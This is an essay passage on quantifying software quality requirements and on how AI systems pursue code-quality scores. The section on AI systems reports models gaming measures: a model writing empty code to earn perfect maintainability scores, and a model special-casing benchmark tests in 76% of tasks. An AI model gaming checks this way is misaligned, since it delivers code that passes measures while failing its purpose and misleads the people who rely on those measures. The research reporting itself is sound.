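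Gilb separates quantifying from measuring. He points out that a wish to travel to the moon in nine picoseconds is a clear requirement, although nobody has measured anything. This is a fair defence of writing numbers down early, since a customer and a developer can then discover that they disagree before any code exists. But a goal that is impractical to measure doesn't provide a completion point. Gilb is also not strict about where the numbers come from, and in his worked example on environmental protection he includes "admitted intuitive guesses" among the permitted ways of measuring.

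He also advises listing 5 to 15 aspects of any critical quality, because qualities such as usability and security always have many dimensions. A team that follows this advice for four qualities will have to set a goal for each of 20 to 60 scales.

### Six-part scenarios

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed a different format, the quality attribute scenario. It describes one event and how the system should respond, in six parts. Two invented scenarios for the exporter could look like this:

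| Part | Performance | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An accountant | A developer new to the code |
| Stimulus | Requests a file of 100,000 invoices | Has to add a tax column |
| Artifact | The export code and the database | The export code |
| Environment | The last day of the month, with 200 other users online | Ordinary development after release |
| Response | The program delivers a complete file | The change works and the old tests still pass |
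| Response measure | Within ten seconds | Within one working day |

The format is good for settling arguments about workload. Whether the exporter's single query is faster than its separate lookups depends on the number of invoices, which the performance scenario specifies. The scenario also specifies how busy the system is, a detail people tend to forget when they write "within ten seconds".

In a security scenario, the source could be someone who registers a formula as a customer name, and the required response could be a file in which the formula does nothing. A tester can check that, but each scenario describes an attack its author already knows about. Satisfying ten scenarios therefore shows only that the system withstands those ten attacks.

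The institute recommends a workshop to decide which scenarios to write. Customers, users, developers and others propose scenarios, merge similar ones and vote on which matter most. Voting is a reasonable way to choose, and it makes clear who chose. But it excludes people who aren't at the workshop, such as a blind person who will use next year's version.

### Qualities as regions

Li, Horkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Non-functional Requirements as Qualities, with a Spice of Ontology*, treat a quality as a function that assigns a value to something, much as length assigns a number of metres to a table. A requirement then states the region in which the value must lie:

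processing time (file search): ≤ 8 seconds

This means that every file search must take eight seconds or less. Before anyone chooses that limit, the region of allowed times might be described only as "acceptable". Softgoals, which have no clear-cut criterion, become goals whose region still has a vague boundary, which the team must make precise.

Sharp regions create a new problem, because one search that takes 8.1 seconds breaks the requirement. Li and colleagues therefore add three operators that relax a requirement in a controlled way:

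- Universality (U) sets the share of cases that must comply. A website that "shall be available" all year round can become one that is available for 99.5% of the year.
- Gradability (G) accepts near misses, so a time slightly over the limit counts as mostly satisfied.
- Agreement (A) sets the share of observers who must agree. An interface that has to be "appealing" passes if 80% of its intended users find it so.

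A team can also combine them. For the exporter, it could use G to accept times that are nearly within two seconds, then U to require such times for 95% of exports.

Li and colleagues tried the approach on 370 requirements that 15 software projects had labelled non-functional. After splitting the compound ones they had 481 statements, of which 333 were already measurable and 143 were vague. Another common fault was asking for too much. They judged 86 statements practically impossible to satisfy, because the wording demanded something of all cases, or of any case, without exception. Only 50 statements gave a percentage of cases, and 16 asked for agreement among observers. (The categories overlap, so a statement such as "all users shall be authenticated" is both measurable and practically impossible.)

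These figures support the objection that much of the vagueness is avoidable. The researchers also rewrote all 58 quality goals of one project, a meeting scheduler, in their notation. For example, at least 90% of new users should learn to reserve a conference room after using the product for five to seven minutes. This shows that the notation can express such goals, but nobody asked the scheduler's customers whether they would have chosen 90% or seven minutes.

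Li and colleagues suggest two ways to find a threshold. One is to ask the customer, "Could you live with less, and if so, how much less?" The other is to measure similar products and use, for example, their average as the limit for "easy to learn". An average is convenient when nobody has a better idea, but if every meeting scheduler on the market is confusing, a new one could meet that limit and still be confusing.

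### When a number isn't worth having

Glinz (2008) accepts that vague quality requirements are traditionally fixed by quantifying them, but says this is not always best. He would write each requirement in whatever form delivers the most value, judged by the risk of getting the requirement wrong. One of his examples, a response time below half a second for 98% of user actions, is easy to check automatically. If five people in one office will use a form, sitting with them for an hour may take less work than defining "novice" and recruiting a hundred novices to test it.

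This seems the better rule. A number helps most where a mistake would have serious consequences and measurement takes little effort, which is often true of performance and less often of maintainability. Under this rule, deliberately leaving a quality without a number can also be a sound decision.

### Error budgets

All these methods produce a target that a team can reach and then forget. Teams that run online services set service level objectives for qualities that need attention for as long as the service exists. A service level objective is a target for how often the service must work properly over a set period. Google's engineers popularised the error budget, which is the amount of failure that the objective permits.

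If the objective is 99.9% over 30 days, the calculation is:

30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 43,200 minutes

0.1% of 43,200 minutes = 43.2 minutes

Suppose the bookkeeping firm adopts this objective for its invoice export. On the 4th of the month, a new release breaks the export for 25 minutes. On the 19th it is down for 16 minutes, which leaves 2.2 minutes of the budget. A five-minute failure on the 22nd uses up the rest. Under the firm's rule, developers then stop releasing new features and work on reliability. About 30 days after the first failure, its 25 minutes drop out of the period, so the budget is positive again and releases resume.

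The firm can treat slowness the same way by counting any export that takes over ten seconds as a failure. It would then usually count exports instead of minutes, so it would allow 50 failures in a month with 50,000 exports.

An error budget helps a team decide each week whether to work on features or reliability, but it doesn't set a point at which reliability is finished. A team that never uses its budget could probably release more often without upsetting customers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, measured work crowds out unmeasured work, but with an error budget the firm measures both feature work and reliability work and agrees in advance when one takes priority.

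Someone still has to choose the target. Raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% shrinks the budget to 4.3 minutes, and the firm might need a second data centre and engineers on call at night. The choice is more a business decision than a technical one, because the right figure depends on what an hour without exports costs the customers and what they will pay to avoid it.

The method suits failures that are frequent, easy to count and individually tolerable. It is a poor fit for security breaches, since an attacker may need only one of the 43 minutes to copy every customer record. It also fits maintainability badly, because a program might undergo too few large changes a year to measure what share of them went well.

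### What AI systems do with a quality score

An AI system can also use a numerical check as a target and keep trying until it passes. Researchers have proposed hundreds of similar techniques, which involve telling the model to write clean code, giving it a static analyser's warnings, having a second model review the result, or training the model on examples of good code. Kadam's review of 628 studies, which covers work up to October 2026, is the broadest account of how well these techniques work.

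Its main finding is that only 70 of the 628 studies (11%) reported on any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. A technique that makes code more secure may therefore make it slower or harder to read without anyone having noticed. More of the studies (84%) measured correctness in some way, to check that the code still worked. But of the 561 cases in which a technique improved its target, correctness also improved in 257, went unreported in 161, and stayed the same, fell or varied in the other 143. Language models did much of the sorting behind these counts, and an independent coder disagreed with about a fifth of the judgments on whether something had improved. Errors of this kind wouldn't change the main finding, because 11% is so low.

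The review also collects cases in which a model satisfied the measure and missed its purpose:

- In one user study, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied a widely used security analyser, CodeQL.
- Output that was effectively empty received a perfect Maintainability Index and had no detectable structural faults.
- A model trained with a reward for quality alone learned to produce empty code or comments.
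- On a benchmark built to tempt models into special-casing the tests, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks.

Empty code is easy to maintain, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would predict the second and third cases when an objective leaves out the program's functions. Kadam describes the usual remedy as counting a quality score only if the program also passes its tests, and judging the result with a different measure from the one used as the objective, though few studies do both.

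### Picking the best of several attempts

Many of these techniques call the model several times per task, whereas the code they are compared with usually comes from a single call. Kadam therefore re-tested ten techniques against best-of-n sampling, a very simple method, using equal numbers of calls. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n separate solutions. A program discards those that fail the examples in the task description and keeps the remaining solution in which static analysers find the fewest problems.

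The table gives some of the results for one open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B. Each method except the single attempt could make up to four calls per task. The judge is a language model that rates readability and maintainability, and the last column shows the share of short programs in CWEval that were both correct and secure.

| Method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Complexity per function | Judge's score (1–5) | Correct and secure |
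|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 49.5% |
| Model criticises and revises its own code | 24.6 | 9.2 | 4.21 | 48.0% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 55.4% |
| Model revises after analyser's warnings | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 | 56.3% |

Self-criticism seems to improve on a single attempt, at least on the first three measures, but it does worse than picking the best of four attempts on all of them. The pattern was similar elsewhere. Kadam compared techniques across four models and four measures that the ranking program didn't use. Best-of-n did at least as well as quality instructions, planning, self-criticism, a reviewing agent and retrieved examples in 13 to 16 of the 16 comparisons with each.

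This is probably because a model's attempts at the same task vary a good deal, so choosing among them improves the result regardless of the technique. Three of the techniques (quality instructions, planning and retrieved examples) also relied on the same ranking program when given extra calls. With one call, instructions and planning made the analyser's counts worse, so their improvement at four calls came from the ranking.

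Feeding the analyser's warnings back to the model is the exception, and comes closest to working towards a completion point. It cut the issues by nearly half compared with best-of-n, but complexity and security were about the same, and the judge scored the code lower, as it did on all four models. A team whose rule is that no change may add warnings would benefit from this method, but it shouldn't assume that fewer warnings mean the code is easier to change.

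Best-of-n has a similar weakness. As Kadam drew more samples from the two Gemma models, the chosen solutions had fewer warnings but failed more of the hidden tests on HumanEval+, an older set of short problems. With more candidates, the program is more likely to find one that has few warnings but is wrong.

Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. By point estimate, 51 improved their target over a single attempt, so most of the published claims hold up in that limited sense. Compared with best-of-n, only 1 of the 66 was better by more than the margin of error, 22 were worse, and 43 differed by less than the margin. About two of the 66 would be expected to beat best-of-n by chance, so the one success is doubtful.

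The results of this comparison depended heavily on the choice of measure. Of 29 techniques meant to improve security, 23 triggered fewer warnings from a security detector than best-of-n did, but only 6 produced more code that was both correct and secure. All 22 techniques meant to improve speed did so when measured by running time, but only 9 did when Kadam counted processor instructions, which vary far less from run to run.

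These results come mostly from short Python programs, and the comparison of 66 techniques used a single mid-sized model. A coding agent working on a large project might gain more from a reviewer or a plan than a model writing one function does. Kadam also matched the number of calls but not the amount of text the models produced. Still, anyone proposing a technique for better code should have to show that it works better than making four attempts and ranking them with a script.

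### Thirteen models compared

If techniques add so little, using a better model may be the easier way to get better code. Kadam gave thirteen current models one attempt at writing code and compared each model's scores with its success in recent programming contests. A correlation near 1 or −1 means the two are almost perfectly related, and one near 0 means they are unrelated.

| Measure | Correlation with contest success |
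|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | −0.96 |
| Judge's score for readability and maintainability | 0.90 |
| Correct and secure, short programs (CWEval) | 0.95 |
| Correct and secure, web services (*BaxBench*) | 0.97 |
| Efficiency by instruction count | 0.22 |
| Efficiency by running time | 0.15 |

So the more capable models wrote cleaner and safer code without special instructions, but not faster code. Yet scores have risen steeply on GSO, where agents have to speed up existing libraries. Kadam's own agent results resolve most of this apparent conflict. Across the thirteen models, success on a benchmark of long programming tasks correlated at 0.95 with GSO scores and at 0.98 with SWE-fficiency scores. More capable models are better at making code fast when speed is the task, but when the task is just to solve a problem, they apparently stop at a solution that is fast enough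 to pass.

A correlation across such a wide range of models is weaker evidence about models close together in that range. The weakest of the thirteen solved about 10% of the long tasks and the strongest over 75%, and a gap that large will dominate any trend. One release can write messier code than the last, as GPT-6 Sol did compared with GPT-5.5 on the SlopCodeBench leaderboard. The trend also has no end point, so a team that waits for better models still has to decide when the code is secure enough to ship.

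### Training agents to look for unstated risks

*SecureVibe*, from September 2026, tries to improve what an agent does before anyone has set a security requirement. Its researchers, mainly from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, first compared a stronger agent with a weaker one, Qwen 3.5 35B, on SusVibes tasks where both had written working code. The weaker agent was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden risk or test for it.

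Among 166 working solutions by the stronger agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, those in which it had planned, coded or tested against the actual vulnerability were more often secure. Security work in general did not help. Solutions in which the agent had run security tests of any kind were slightly less likely to be secure, perhaps because it tests more on harder tasks.

*SecureVibe* therefore trains the weaker agent in two stages. In the first, it learns from 1,648 successful examples of four kinds of work:

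1. Building a feature from an ordinary description that says nothing specific about its risks.
2. Building a feature when the prompt names the likely vulnerability.
3. Reading a description and naming the vulnerabilities the feature could have.
4. Writing a security test, which counts as successful only if it can tell the vulnerable version of the program from the safe one.

The second stage has two variants. One rewards the agent's own attempts. A solution that fails the functional tests scores −0.5 even if it is secure, one that works but is vulnerable scores 0.5, and one that passes both sets of tests scores 1. The other uses hints. A copy of the same model receives the task and a description of the attack, and the agent, which receives only the task, learns to imitate the copy's choices. For the invoice exporter, the hint would be that a customer might register a formula as a name, while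 the agent would receive only the request for a CSV file. Hints that gave only the type of vulnerability barely helped, so the researchers used ones with concrete malicious inputs.

The training improved the joint rate by up to 6.9 percentage points on *BaxBench*. The most interesting result comes from 78 SusVibes tasks that involve types of weakness absent from the training data:

| Training | Working solutions | Working and secure solutions |
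|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 78 | 6 of 78 |
| First stage only | 24 of 78 | 10 of 78 |
| First stage and rewards | 26 of 78 | 12 of 78 |
| First stage and hints | 30 of 78 | 15 of 78 |

With hints, the joint rate rose from 7.7% to 19.2%. The secure share of working solutions rose from 38% to 50%. If it had stayed at 38%, about 11 of the 30 working solutions would have been secure, rather than 15. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from writing more code that works, so the rise in the joint rate overstates how much the agent's security habits improved. The method also raised the score on the general benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 4.1 points.

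On PatchEval-Gen, another set of tasks from real projects, the joint rate rose only from 13.3% to 15.3%. Even that gain may be overstated, because the paper's appendix indicates that the second stage trained on as many tasks as the test set contained, and they may have been the same tasks. The agent is also far weaker than the leading models, which may already have some of these habits.

The results modestly support the prediction that agents neglect a quality less when training rewards it. Rewards added only two secure solutions beyond what the agent had learned from examples, and hints added five. The researchers explain that an agent that rarely succeeds gets few rewards to learn from. Unlike adding a security reminder to each request, training doesn't require users to remember anything. During training, a solution still counts as secure if it passes the researchers' tests, so the agent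 learns to look for the kinds of attack that somebody has already written a test for.

### Proofs of a stated property

AI systems can now reach a completion point for a precisely stated part of security. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A computer checks every step of such a proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small programs that developers had written to test the libraries with random data. For every input below 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Nothing is left to test for this property until someone changes the code, though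 the guarantee assumes a particular model of the processor and operating system.

Almost nobody wants a program to crash, so the researchers could state the no-crash requirement once and apply it to 123 libraries. Most other rules about what software may do are specific to one program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that faults breaking a program's implicit rules rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an exporter can copy a malicious formula into a file without crashing. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, leaving the choice of the right specification as the hard part. The 64-megabyte limit is a small example of such a choice.
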